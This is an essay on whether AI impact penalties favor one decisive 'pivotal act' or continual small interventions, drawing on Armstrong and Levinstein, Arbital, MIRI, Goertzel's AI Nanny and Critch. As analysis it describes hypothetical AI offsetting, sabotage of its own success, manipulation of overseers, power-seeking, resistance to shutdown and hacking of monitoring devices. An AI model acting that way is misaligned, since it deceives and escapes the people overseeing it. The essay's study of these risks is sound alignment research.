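# Do impact penalties favor one decisive intervention or continual small ones?

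## The question and the ideas it rests on

An impact penalty lowers an AI system's score in proportion to how much the system changes the world. It is meant to produce an AI that does its job and otherwise leaves things roughly as it found them, without designers having to list every possible harm in advance. Most examples in the technical work are everyday tasks, such as a robot carrying a box across a room without breaking a vase in its way. The idea is harder to apply when the job itself is to change the course of events.

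Suppose the operators of a powerful AI tell it to stop anyone from building a catastrophic AI, and its score includes an impact penalty. It could carry out a decisive intervention, one large action that removes the danger, such as disabling all the hardware on which a dangerous system could run, and then stop. Or it could take up continual policing, watching the world's laboratories and making many small interventions, such as blocking a chip order or spoiling a training run, for as long as the danger lasts. The penalty will push the AI toward one course or the other, and people have their own reasons to prefer one or the other.

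In practice, an AI may have to combine a decisive intervention with continual smaller ones. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) probably won't be able to melt the world's AI chips with tiny robots. Instead, it would have to break into rival projects' software to sabotage them, then keep up elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones.

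No published work appears to directly address whether impact penalties favor one decisive intervention or continual small ones. Writers on "pivotal acts" discuss what people should ask a powerful AI to do, while work on side effects covers how to keep an AI from causing damage as it carries out a task. Any answer is therefore partly an inference from definitions that researchers wrote with simple examples in mind, such as vases and conveyor belts.

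### The penalty

The basic form comes from Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They give the AI the score

U = u − μR

Here u measures how well the AI does at its assigned goal, such as filtering spam. R measures how much the world with the AI switched on differs from the world without it. The scaling factor μ sets how heavily impact counts against success. The AI chooses the course of action it expects to give the highest U.

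Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on u but not on R, and they set it low enough that the AI can get close to it without much difficulty. They do this to keep the AI from accepting a huge impact in exchange for a huge success. If u counted paperclips without limit, for example, enough of them could outweigh the ruin of the Earth. When u runs only from 0 to 1, the AI can gain at most one point over doing nothing, so it will never accept an impact greater than 1/μ.

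In a prevention task, u might be 1 if nobody has built a catastrophic AI by some date and 0 otherwise. An action that raises the chance of success from 60 to 90 percent adds 0.3 to the expected value of u, and the AI takes it only if the expected μR is less than 0.3. The penalty also has to stop the AI from adding effort to raise the chance of success from 99 percent to 99.9, because the ceiling on u does not do this by itself.

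If R had a ceiling, an AI that reached it could do any amount of further damage without further penalty. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a version of this problem. Every action disturbs every particle in its future at least a little. If the measure simply counts the things disturbed, all actions have the same maximal impact, and the penalty no longer affects which one the AI picks.

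One of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures has a ceiling. They describe the world by a list of millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and sort possible futures by the values of those variables. R is then the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any one set of values, so it cannot exceed 1. If u runs from 0 to 1, designers would need a μ above 1 for the penalty on the largest possible impact to outweigh a perfect score on the task.

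Nobody knows the right μ in advance. One could start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI acts, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single reduction might take the AI from useless to dangerous. Some tasks may have no good μ. They write that if people ask a single low-impact AI to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, the penalty will prevent it from doing so, because saving the planet is a very large impact. Stopping a catastrophic AI looks like the same kind of task.

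Later work keeps this form but applies the penalty at each time step. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides such penalties into a baseline (what to compare the world with), a deviation measure (how to count the difference) and a scale, which corresponds to μ. Whether many small penalties add up to more than one large one depends on all three.

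### Doing nothing, and since when

The baseline is the course of events against which the penalty measures impact. Designers usually build it from a null action, which stands for doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the null action as one with the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Victoria Krakovna's name on LessWrong) gives an example that shows how much the details matter. A household robot has to go to the store, and it must open the front door to leave the house. At any moment, its null action is to do nothing.

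The fixed inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had never acted. In that world the door has been shut all afternoon. If the robot walks off down the street and leaves the door open, the real world differs from the baseline at every step until someone shuts the door. The robot can lower its penalty by going back to close it.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had acted as it did until now but did nothing at this step. Once the robot is on the path, the door is open whether the robot keeps moving or does nothing, so the open door no longer adds to the penalty. The robot incurred its penalty when it opened the door, and it has no reason to close the door.

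Which baseline is better depends on the task. In one example, which Lindner and colleagues take from a 2020 paper by Krakovna and others, a robot opens a door, and wind from outside can then come in and knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline can account for this if the designers have the AI predict what would happen later if it did nothing more. But the robot then incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and shutting the door afterwards does not cancel that penalty. The fixed baseline handles this case correctly but goes wrong in others. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which introduced the stepwise baseline, describes a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from disposal. If the robot had never acted, the vase would be gone, so the rescued vase is a lasting deviation from the fixed baseline. A robot with that baseline might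 save the vase, collect the reward, and then dispose of the vase anyway. Undoing a result or adding a counter-effect to bring measured impact back down is called offsetting.

The vase rescue is a small example of a prevention task. The operators want to avert what happens by default, and the baseline includes that outcome. In a comment under the same post, Vika states that a baseline indicates what happens by default, not what should happen.

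"Never acted" is also slightly ambiguous. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody ever turned the AI on. Much of the later work compares it with one in which the AI is present but takes the null action at every step. Lindner and colleagues note that these differ slightly, because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. The difference hardly matters for a cleaning robot, but it might matter a good deal for a watcher (this goes beyond anything in their paper), since a known watcher deters people even when it does nothing. That deterrence counts as impact when the baseline is a world without the AI, but it may not when the baseline is a world with an idle AI.

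### Pivotal acts, tasks and mission creep

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. One example is preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences. Another is using a limited AI to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at ten thousand times normal speed, which would give them decades or centuries of unhurried work on making AI safe. Curing cancer is not a pivotal act, because it would not reduce the danger from AI.

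A pivotal act is defined by its consequences, and the definition leaves its form open, although the word "act" suggests a single event. A decisive intervention could be pivotal, and perhaps so could years of policing in which no single step mattered much. Arbital counts a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

A task-directed AI carries out orders of limited scope, each of which it can finish. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* also calls it a "genie", Nick Bostrom's term, and contrasts it with a "sovereign" that pursues long-term goals in the world autonomously. "Paint all cars pink" is a task because it takes a bounded amount of effort and ends when the cars are pink. "Disable these machines by Friday" would also be a task. "See to it that nobody ever builds a catastrophic AI" is an order the AI could never finish, unless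 someone divided it into tasks.

Low impact is one of the open problems in building a genie, and it is hard to reconcile with the pivotal act that people want a genie to perform. *Low impact* says that such an act has a vast impact "on many galaxies that will not be turned into paperclips". The designers do not want that consequence to dominate the impact measure, and they do not want the AI to cancel it by offsetting. But exempting everything that follows from a completed task would permit too much, such as pink paint made of machines that keep copying themselves.

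Mission creep is the growth of a mandate beyond its original purpose, means or duration. The standard example is military. American troops went to Somalia in 1992 to get food to people starving in a famine and a civil war. By October 1993 they were conducting raids to capture a warlord, and eighteen of them died in one such raid. Beech's *Mission Creep*, a 1996 monograph from a US Army staff college, uses a narrower definition, in which the added tasks must directly conflict with the intended outcomes. The wider sense is more useful for an AI on watch, because it covers a watch that lasts ten years longer than anyone planned, even if each day's work still serves the original aim.

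### What the penalty favors and what is safe

An impact penalty favors the course with the highest expected U, which one could in principle calculate once designers have fixed u, R, μ and a baseline. That course may not be the safest for people. Safety depends on how likely each course is to fail, who gets hurt if it does, and who ends up with power over whom. It is easy to confuse what the penalty favors with what is safe, because designers add the penalty for safety and "low impact" sounds much like "harmless".

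Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI driving on a highway will likely crash if it does nothing. With a stepwise baseline, the AI incurs no penalty for letting go of the wheel and may incur one for steering. They regard finding safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that researchers must solve before anyone can use impact penalties in such tasks. Continual policing of AI projects would seem to be a task of this kind.

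*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses human preferences to compare an agent's outcomes with what would have happened had nobody deployed it. An agent does harm if it leaves things worse than this baseline, and the harm is more catastrophic the further the outcome falls toward a world that bears no relation to what people want. The impact penalty uses a similar baseline but measures only how far the outcome is from it, whether the outcome is better or worse. If a catastrophe was coming anyway, R is therefore large for an AI that prevents it and close to zero for an AI that stands by.

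R may barely capture some dangers. Andrew Critch's essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that it is unsafe for a single actor to try to bring about a pivotal outcome, and that humanity should not advocate it. Critch builds on a remark by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that nothing able to prevent every other AGI "is passively safe in virtue of its weakness". *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* adds that a weak attempt could fail or escalate to a nuclear conflict. A single act might therefore incur the lower penalty yet be more dangerous. Conversely, a watch made up of mild steps might incur a low penalty while giving an AI influence over every laboratory on Earth.

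Some penalties would count part of that. Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. It counts gains as well as losses so that an agent would be penalized for avoiding shutdown. An AI that gathered power while keeping watch would also be penalized, provided the gain showed up in the comparison with the baseline. The penalty's weight depends on the scale, which Turner and colleagues loosely describe as the designers' estimate of how badly they may have specified the task.

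## The case for one minimal act, then stopping

The best-known argument for a decisive intervention comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that whoever builds the first powerful AI should use it for one job, stopping later AIs from destroying the world. The job should demand as little of the AI as possible, and people should decide what happens afterwards. Low impact was one of several properties he hoped would make such an AI safe enough to use.

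### A job with an end

Yudkowsky was mainly comparing this with an autonomous sovereign, which designers could build safely only if they gave it a nearly complete account of what people value. Arbital's entry on task-directed AI argues that a task should be easier, though only a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The AI can finish a task within a limited region of space and time, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. Its users can also answer questions before and during the work. Designers still have to explain what counts as curing cancer without killing patients, but that is a smaller job than explaining all of human values.

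A goal can look limited and still call for endless effort. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* takes its example from Disney's cartoon of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise. The goal is confined to one place and has a deadline and a maximum score. But a broomstick that maximizes its expected score can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera might be faulty. Adding another bucket always makes success slightly more likely, so for every plan there is another that takes more effort and has a slightly higher expected score. The broomstick therefore keeps adding water and floods the workshop.

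The remedy is to change the broomstick's decision rule so that it accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, carries it out and stops.

A decisive intervention could go wrong in the same way, although Arbital does not discuss this case. An AI that maximizes the probability that nobody builds a catastrophic AI in the next ten years has a reason to check its work after disabling the machines, and then to watch the laboratories in case it missed one, so its single act would turn into continual policing. A threshold such as 95 percent would let the AI stop, but it would not keep its impact low. The broomstick could still meet the threshold by flooding the workshop, or fill the cauldron properly and destroy the world after 1 p.m. Designers would need an impact penalty, or something like it, to rule out those plans. They would also have to check the AI's internal processes, since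 a process that improved memory efficiency "as far as possible" would have no natural end, whatever the AI's main goal.

In the comments under the entry on task-directed AI, Yudkowsky proposes that people give the AI a short-term objective, then check its description of its plan and the likely consequences. The AI then acts, and they look at the results before asking for anything more. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that involving a person in every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical. He preferred an AI that predicts what instruction a person would give and asks only occasionally. Yudkowsky replied that predicting human judgments so thoroughly is probably much harder than getting "a conservative low-impact genie to make a burrito".

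Neither of them was comparing a single act with long-term monitoring, but Christiano's is a stronger objection to monitoring. Operators could spend months reviewing a single plan. An AI that polices every laboratory in the world might raise more questions in a day than its operators could answer in a year, so it would have to predict most of their answers.

A task-directed AI has one obvious disadvantage, according to the entry: moral hazard. The makers of a sovereign face temptation mostly while they are building it, but the users of a task-directed AI face it for as long as they use it. That is another reason to use the AI once and then switch it off, provided the people in charge would do so.

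On the claim about power, Arbital's *Limited AGI* suggests that designers may be able to leave out abilities a small job doesn't need, which is safer than including them and trusting the AI to use them well. This is difficult partly because an AI has a reason to increase its own abilities in pursuit of nearly any goal. Its abilities also tend to come from general machinery, so there is no separate module for thinking about cars that designers could make weaker than the one for planes.

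### What "minimal" means

Yudkowsky wanted the act to be minimal in danger, which isn't necessarily the same as minimal in impact. Arbital's *Minimality principle* assumes that, when people build the first AGI, every small increase in its power brings a small increase in danger. It concludes that this AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps the next ones from destroying the world six months later. A plan's danger depends on the thinking the AI must do to carry it out, so the least dangerous plan isn't necessarily the one with the fewest risky-looking physical actions.

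A 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky shows how different those two standards can be. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested that the pivotal act could be to make progress on alignment faster than people can. This sounds mild because the AI would only be solving intellectual problems, but Yudkowsky replied that it would be even more dangerous than engineering nanotechnology, since the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He expected the first usable alignment method to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it did not need. Ngo was not convinced, and thought people might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less inclined to pursue goals in it.

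Yudkowsky would rather risk an AI that releases microscopic machines than one that writes research papers, even though an impact penalty would probably favor the papers because they directly disturb far less of the world.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is using self-replicating nanotechnology to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which most AI systems run. He does not propose doing this. The machines would have to work in the open world, whose complications make the act needlessly hard to align. He told Ngo that he had an easier act in mind but did not name it, because it was also politically unacceptable. The case for a minimal act therefore lacks a worked example of the act its best-known advocate would choose.

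The minimality principle also applies to the AI's own thinking. If some kind of thinking is dangerous but occasionally necessary, the AI should do it as few times as possible. Arbital's example is a search for strategies across every possible domain at once. Designers might confine routine operations to one domain, make the wider searches rare and visible, and require operators to approve each one and check its results.

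This could affect the choice between one act and many, though Arbital does not apply it that way. If policing the world's laboratories means outwitting people who are hiding from the AI, it requires dangerous thinking repeatedly for years. But if the policing consists of narrow routines, such as counting chips, it might involve less dangerous thinking than a single ingenious act.

### Fifty researchers

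Arbital's fullest example of a pivotal act is uploading fifty researchers. The operators have a "behaviorist genie", a task-directed AI that is not allowed to model human minds in great detail but can build and use nanotechnology. They tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little simulation error as possible. The AI works out how to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases, and the operators then use the device to upload the researchers.

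At ten thousand times normal speed, the copies live through a century in less than four days. If a rival is three months from building a dangerous AI, the copies have about 2,500 years to study alignment and check one another's work.

The AI's work ends once it has produced the device. It does not attack or monitor anyone, and it does not need to know what a good future looks like. Uploading the researchers would not save the world by itself, because they might still fail. Arbital counts the uploading as pivotal because the best strategy afterwards is drastically different from the best strategy before.

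The same entry compares AI development to dealing cards until one of the deck's few aces turns up. The aces stand for superintelligences, red for a good outcome and black for a disaster. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red is pivotal, even though the dealing continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is welcome but not pivotal, and neither is one that slows the dealing by 1 percent. By that standard, one small intervention, such as blocking a shipment of chips, would almost never be pivotal, regardless of what a thousand of them might achieve together.

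The uploading plan has its own problems. Arbital lists an open problem of how to specify a simulation accurately enough to keep the uploaded person from going mad. Fifty people who can do a century's work in four days would also hold great power over everyone else, which is close to Critch's objection to pivotal acts by a single group.

### When success counts as impact

Uploading fifty people disturbs little at first beyond some brains and a building full of computers, but if it works, it changes everything that comes after. A naive impact penalty would then reward the AI for offsetting those later effects. In an example from Arbital's entry on low impact, an AI told to cure cancer with minimal impact might kill other people to keep the world's death rate unchanged.

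A rough formula makes the problem clearer. It applies Armstrong and Levinstein's score to a case that neither they nor Arbital work through. Suppose the task is to disable a set of machines, and u is 1 once the AI has done so. Let p be the amount by which this lowers the probability of catastrophe. Let D be the distance between a future with the catastrophe and one without it, and d the size of everything else that the act disturbs. If these distances simply add up, the score for acting is about

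U = 1 − μ(pD + d)

The AI gets 0 for doing nothing. D covers many galaxies, so unless μ is extremely small, μpD is greater than 1 and the AI leaves the machines alone. If the designers make μ small enough for the AI to act, d hardly matters. A side effect a trillion times smaller than D could still ruin the Earth, but it would lower the AI's score by only a few trillionths of a point.

Whatever the value of μ, the AI also scores higher when p is lower. It gets full credit for disabling the machines and a smaller penalty if that does no lasting good. It therefore has a reason to choose a method that rivals can quickly reverse, or to help them replace the machines.

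Exempting the consequences of the completed task from the penalty would remove pD from the formula, and the AI would then have no reason to undermine its own success. But the exemption would cover every consequence of the task after the cars are pink, including both the owners' surprise and whatever the self-copying nanomachines in the paint do next. The AI would not be penalized if the machines kept multiplying and ate bystanders.

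People can easily say which of these they mind, but that is a value judgment, and a low-impact AI was meant to avoid the need to teach it values. If the AI could already tell good consequences from bad ones, its designers could penalize the bad ones directly.

Arbital considers a rule that would not depend on values, in which the penalty exempts only those consequences that most methods of doing a task share. Most methods of painting cars pink lead people to notice, so that consequence would be exempt. Only a few lead to spreading machines, so that one would be penalized. In the entry's counterexample, people tell an AI to shut down a nuclear plant. They want it to take special care to avoid releasing radioactivity, not to aim for the amount typical of a shutdown.

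The typicality test looks even worse for a decisive intervention, though Arbital does not apply the test to one. Most ways of disabling a set of machines would probably delay rivals for only a few months, until they bought new ones. A method with lasting effects is unusual, so the test would penalize it for the consequence that makes it worth using. One commenter on LessWrong imagined nanomachines that destroy GPUs, are extremely hard to eradicate and otherwise do very little. They would be much like the machines in the pink paint, except that their persistence is the purpose of the plan.

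Operators could instead list the allowed consequences by hand. For a cancer cure, the list might include people feeling healthier and more people being alive and using resources. The AI would then minimize all other effects. Arbital suggests that a short list might be enough for an AI's normal work. But the AI could lower its penalty by getting more consequences added to the list, so designers would have to make sure it did not try to influence the people who write it.

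The entry also suggests a fallback in which the AI uses the measure to rank a plan's consequences by size, then asks its operators about every large one before acting. People would then judge which effects are good, without needing a rule. This suits a single plan that operators have time to study, but it still requires a measure that catches every effect people would consider large. Nobody has such a measure, or a way to separate allowed consequences from forbidden ones without relying on values.

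### How much time one act buys

According to Arbital's entry on pivotal acts, in the nice case the AI would prevent hostile superintelligences "only temporarily". The entry does not explain why a temporary block is nicer. Presumably a permanent one would be harder to undo if it were a mistake, and it might also rule out good superintelligences. But the danger may return once a temporary block ends.

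Melting every GPU is a clear case, because factories can make more. Someone on LessWrong therefore argued that the melting would not be pivotal unless something also kept people from building new chips. That could mean leaving machines behind, melting GPUs again, or watching the factories permanently.

A longer argument on the same forum is that an act might gain little time even if it stops every rival for good. People would still have to decide what to build next, and pressures inside the winning project might force them to launch a sovereign quickly. In one scenario where nearly everything else has gone right, researchers know of many goals for the sovereign that would lead to an excellent future, and only one proposed goal has a hidden flaw. That goal combines everyone's wishes using a formula whose problem is obvious once someone points it out, and it would lead humanity to die out peacefully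 and without complaint over a few dozen generations. If its supporters win the political contest before anyone spots the flaw, the act that prevented one extinction will have led quickly to another.

One reader objected that the story misuses the term "pivotal act", because an act that does not buy ample time is not pivotal. Another pointed out that Arbital's definition has no such requirement. An act qualifies if it drastically improves the odds, and uploading the researchers does that even though they may not finish. The first reader accepted this.

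Defining a pivotal act more broadly, so that it must provide ample time, would not help the operators, because they could not be sure beforehand whether an act was pivotal and might learn only years later that they had stopped too soon. They could then act again. If each act gave them ten years and the research took forty, they would need four acts, and their strategy would amount to infrequent policing rather than one decisive intervention.

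### What became of the plan

MIRI (2017) published a version of this strategy in a fundraising appeal, reasoning backwards from a good future. Humanity would need a "stable period" to work out what it wants and, perhaps, how to make fully autonomous AI safe. Before that, somebody would have to end the "acute risk period", the years in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was with a technology developed using task-directed AI, an AI that would automate "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks". It called this system a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned AGI with only the capabilities the job requires. A later note clarifies that the term does not mean "minimally aligned", and that developers should make alignment their top priority while also keeping capabilities low.

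The stable period partly answers the worry about time, because the act only has to remove the deadline, not settle the future. MIRI expected catastrophe if people rushed irreversible decisions about the long term. But the appeal does not specify how long the stable period would last or who would maintain it.

It also sets demanding conditions. The project would need strong security, trustworthy leadership and enough of a lead to spend substantial time on safety. Its developers would have to understand what problems each part of their AI was working on. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all these conditions.

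By MIRI's own account, its leaders had become pessimistic by 2020 that existing research would produce results in time. In the conversation with Ngo a year later, Yudkowsky still wanted the "least dangerous, most easily aligned" thing to do with an AGI. He thought that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a very few groups had AGI, and that one of them would have to act in that time.

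Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) still requires a pivotal act but denies that an easy one exists: "There are no pivotal weak acts." A weak AI is safe because it can do little, so building one does not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. To prevent every other project from succeeding, an AI would have to do things that people cannot work out for themselves, and Yudkowsky thinks any AI that can do so is dangerous unless its designers have made it safe.

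Developers could not practice the act either. They might train an AI on millions of attempts at something harmless, but they could not fail a thousand times at burning all the GPUs without people noticing. The AI's good behavior would have to carry over from safe training to a dangerous job on the first try. *AGI Ruin* also casts doubt on the hope of giving an AI only the abilities its task needs, since an algorithm that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

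This is consistent with the minimality principle, since there could still be a least dangerous plan, but Yudkowsky had concluded that nobody was on course to carry out even that one safely. If he is right, an impact penalty cannot do much to help. A penalty strict enough to keep an AI harmless would also keep it from doing anything pivotal. If the designers relaxed it enough to allow a pivotal act, safety would depend on whether they had got everything else right.

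In 2023 MIRI shifted much of its effort to public communication and began to press instead for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), an introduction written for MIRI's website, argues that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" in the title is a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques.

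The book's website carried a draft treaty, and MIRI (2025) reports that its technical governance team then developed it into a fuller agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes this agreement, which would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. It would last until development could go ahead without the risk of catastrophe. MIRI now says that until someone has solved the alignment problem, "the only reasonable response" is to stop AI development altogether.

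In May, MIRI (2026) repeated that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) look back on a summer in which OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked other companies. The three writers are still asking readers to pass the book on.

An international halt is closer to continual policing than to a decisive intervention, except that governments would do the policing. MIRI lists chip monitoring and tamper-proof checks on how people use chips among the details it wants to work out. *AGI Ruin* had already argued that powerful actors would only delay the danger by holding back together, and that removing the time limit would require completely stopping progress in both hardware and software worldwide.

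Yudkowsky's objection to the single act was that nobody was on course to safely build an AI strong enough to perform it. An AI able to police every laboratory on Earth would presumably have to be about as strong, so his support for a halt does not mean that he came to prefer an AI that makes many small interventions.

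## The case for many small steps

People who prefer many small steps to one large one have meant two different things. The first is a standing AI guardian that monitors the world and intervenes whenever it detects a danger. The second is a process spread over many companies and governments, with no single decisive actor. Someone could easily support the second and strongly object to the first.

These two proposals, and the more recent ones that resemble them, limit who may act, what an AI may do or how capable it may become. None of them is an impact penalty, because none lowers an AI's score for changing the world. They are therefore relevant to which course is safer, but only indirectly to which course a penalty would favor.

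### A nanny for two hundred years

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) is an early and detailed proposal for a guardian. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, observes that advancing technology lets people do more and more damage with less money, education and intelligence. He argues that regulators are too slow to keep up, and that a country that gave up AI would only give its rivals an advantage. Nobody knows how to build a "Friendly AI", one that keeps humane goals while it rewrites itself into something vastly smarter than people. He therefore suggests first building a less ambitious system to delay the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence, while people work out how to make it go well.

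The Nanny would still be very powerful. In Goertzel's rough comparison, it would be as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation in people's homes.

Goertzel relies on built-in goals to keep the Nanny in check. It would have strong inhibitions against changing those goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would also be inhibited from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and it would have to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it had misunderstood its goals.

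The Nanny must also help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food, water and housing, and it must prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. This last mandate makes it a police force. The wording covers threats to the Nanny's work, which is broader than threats to people. It might cover a device for switching the Nanny off, although Goertzel does not discuss that, and the Nanny could interpret it much more broadly over the years.

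Within 200 years the Nanny has to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI, rather than return it to people. It is named after a nanny because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. Its job is a little like a task because it has an end, but the deadline is the only limit, and until then the Nanny decides for itself what needs doing.

Goertzel admits that the 200-year term is somewhat arbitrary. If people learned to build a Friendly AI after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180 to use it, which he thinks is tolerable because life under the Nanny would be pleasant. If they still hadn't learned after 200 years, they could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. In a 2012 journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

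Goertzel calls the idea odious, though no more so than government, and says he wants people to think about it, not rush to build it. He acknowledges that somebody would have to install the Nanny without everyone else's permission, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they do now. The developers might also build in a secret override that made it obey only them. Goertzel replies that rivals who suspected this might capture and torture the developers to get the password, and that an open, international project would reduce the risk. He answers only "Oops" to the question of what would happen if people found a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

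Although the Nanny's daily interventions might be small, switching it on would be about as large and irreversible as any pivotal act. Goertzel wants people to get a feel for the system before giving it too much power, which would make the launch more gradual. But at some point the Nanny must be strong enough to overrule everyone on Earth, and from then on people can correct it only if it lets them.

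Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a different objection in a 2012 paper. According to *Nanny AI*, a short wiki entry on the proposal, they suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI. If they are right, anyone who could build a safe Nanny would be close to being able to build the AI it was supposed to give people more time to develop.

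A year earlier, Goertzel had answered a stronger version of this objection, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a Friendly AI, and found it wholly implausible. An AI that radically rewrites itself has to keep its goals through every rewrite, and its makers face a huge and probably irreducible uncertainty about something so much smarter than they are. The Nanny would not be allowed to rewrite itself this way, so building it would be "merely" a very difficult engineering project.

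That removes one hard problem, but somebody still has to specify the Nanny's goals well enough that it does not come to interpret them in a way nobody intended. Goertzel concedes that this has no perfect solution. His partial remedy is to make the Nanny open to correction, but he accepts that it might misinterpret that goal too. The rule about majorities raises a similar difficulty, because the Nanny has to predict what billions of people would think of plans they have never heard of. That requires the detailed modeling of human judgment that Yudkowsky hoped a limited AI could do without. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore seem to be right about goals, even if Goertzel is right about self-modification.

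Goertzel's reply on power is weaker. The researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power whatever their goals. Goertzel answers that this applies to an AI competing with others of roughly equal strength, and that the Nanny would have no such competitors. But it would have none because its designers had told it to prevent them from emerging for two centuries, so it would work to keep its power even without the drive Omohundro describes.

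### A pivot with no single actor

Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity may need a large change of course, which he calls a pivotal outcome. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he objects to getting the whole change from one agent, whether a person, an institution or an AI system. He calls it a pivotal act when one institution imposes the change, and a pivotal process when several states and companies each bring about a different part.

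By this definition, Critch would still object to an AI Nanny that made a million tiny interventions, because one agent would be making all of them. His distinction depends on how many parties act, which is separate from how many actions they take. A coalition of forty governments could agree on a single decisive step, and one laboratory could do continual policing by itself. His argument supports continual small interventions only when many different parties make them.

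Critch's example of a pivotal outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet is far more secure and a worldwide network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to physically shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. One company might design the devices, another build them, and various governments install them in their own territory. Critch asks readers to assume that this would be enough to make the world safe, though he doesn't insist that it would, so that they can concentrate on how it comes about.

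Most of his case concerns what happens before anyone acts. If a laboratory intends to use its first AGI to burn everyone else's GPUs, other laboratories will fear that it is about to do something drastic and destroy the world by mistake. That makes them more desperate to build AGI first and carry out a pivotal act of their own, which speeds up the race the plan was meant to end.

The plan is also bad for the laboratory, because it needs staff willing to violate property laws and national borders for the greater good. A chief executive has reason to be nervous about such people, since one of them might slip out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company. Critch thinks these side effects alone could outweigh the act's benefit or prevent it from happening.

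He argues that a distributed process would cause less alarm, because no group would appear to be planning to change the whole world by itself. It would also be safer, because the changes would arrive piecemeal. He does not predict that it will succeed, and says it would require solving a great many coordination problems.

This is a good argument against announcing a plan for a pivotal act, and against being an organization that others suspect of having one. Whether it favors the distributed process depends on what that process would involve, which Yudkowsky questioned in the comments. He asked who would run the pulse emitters and monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He sarcastically described the answer as a global dictatorship. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening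 such things are. A vague proposal sounds less frightening, but nobody can tell whether it is until someone fills in the details.

Other readers supplied some of those details. One pointed out that such devices might amount to missiles with conventional explosives, in which case a false alarm would fire one. Firing one from the United States at a suspected AI in China or Russia could start a war. Another argued that software able to recognize a rogue AI would have to be large, complex and constantly updated, so a sufficiently capable AI could probably hack it. The AI could suppress the alarm, move to shielded computers, or falsely signal that the emitters had fired.

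These objections apply to one rough example, which Critch had said needed many improvements, but they show that a process can be as coercive as a single act. Spreading the work across institutions changes how threatening it looks while it is happening, and perhaps who can abuse it afterwards. Someone must still be able to shut down a computer whose owner wants to keep it running.

### The quarrel over heroic actions

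One LessWrong commenter proposed that people stop using the term "pivotal act". The commenter argued that it artificially divides the range of possible actions into pivotal ones and everything else. They also argued that it encourages people to think up heroic deeds, which are mostly not how anyone makes a complex system safer.

The critic's example was a nuclear power plant. Engineers make a plant safe by adding layers of protection in many places, so that one failure does not lead to the next. Most of a plant's safety comes from routine measures like these, though heroes can make a difference in an emergency. Firefighters might provide cooling at the last moment, and a SWAT team that stormed the control room at Chernobyl and shut the reactor down properly would have prevented the disaster.

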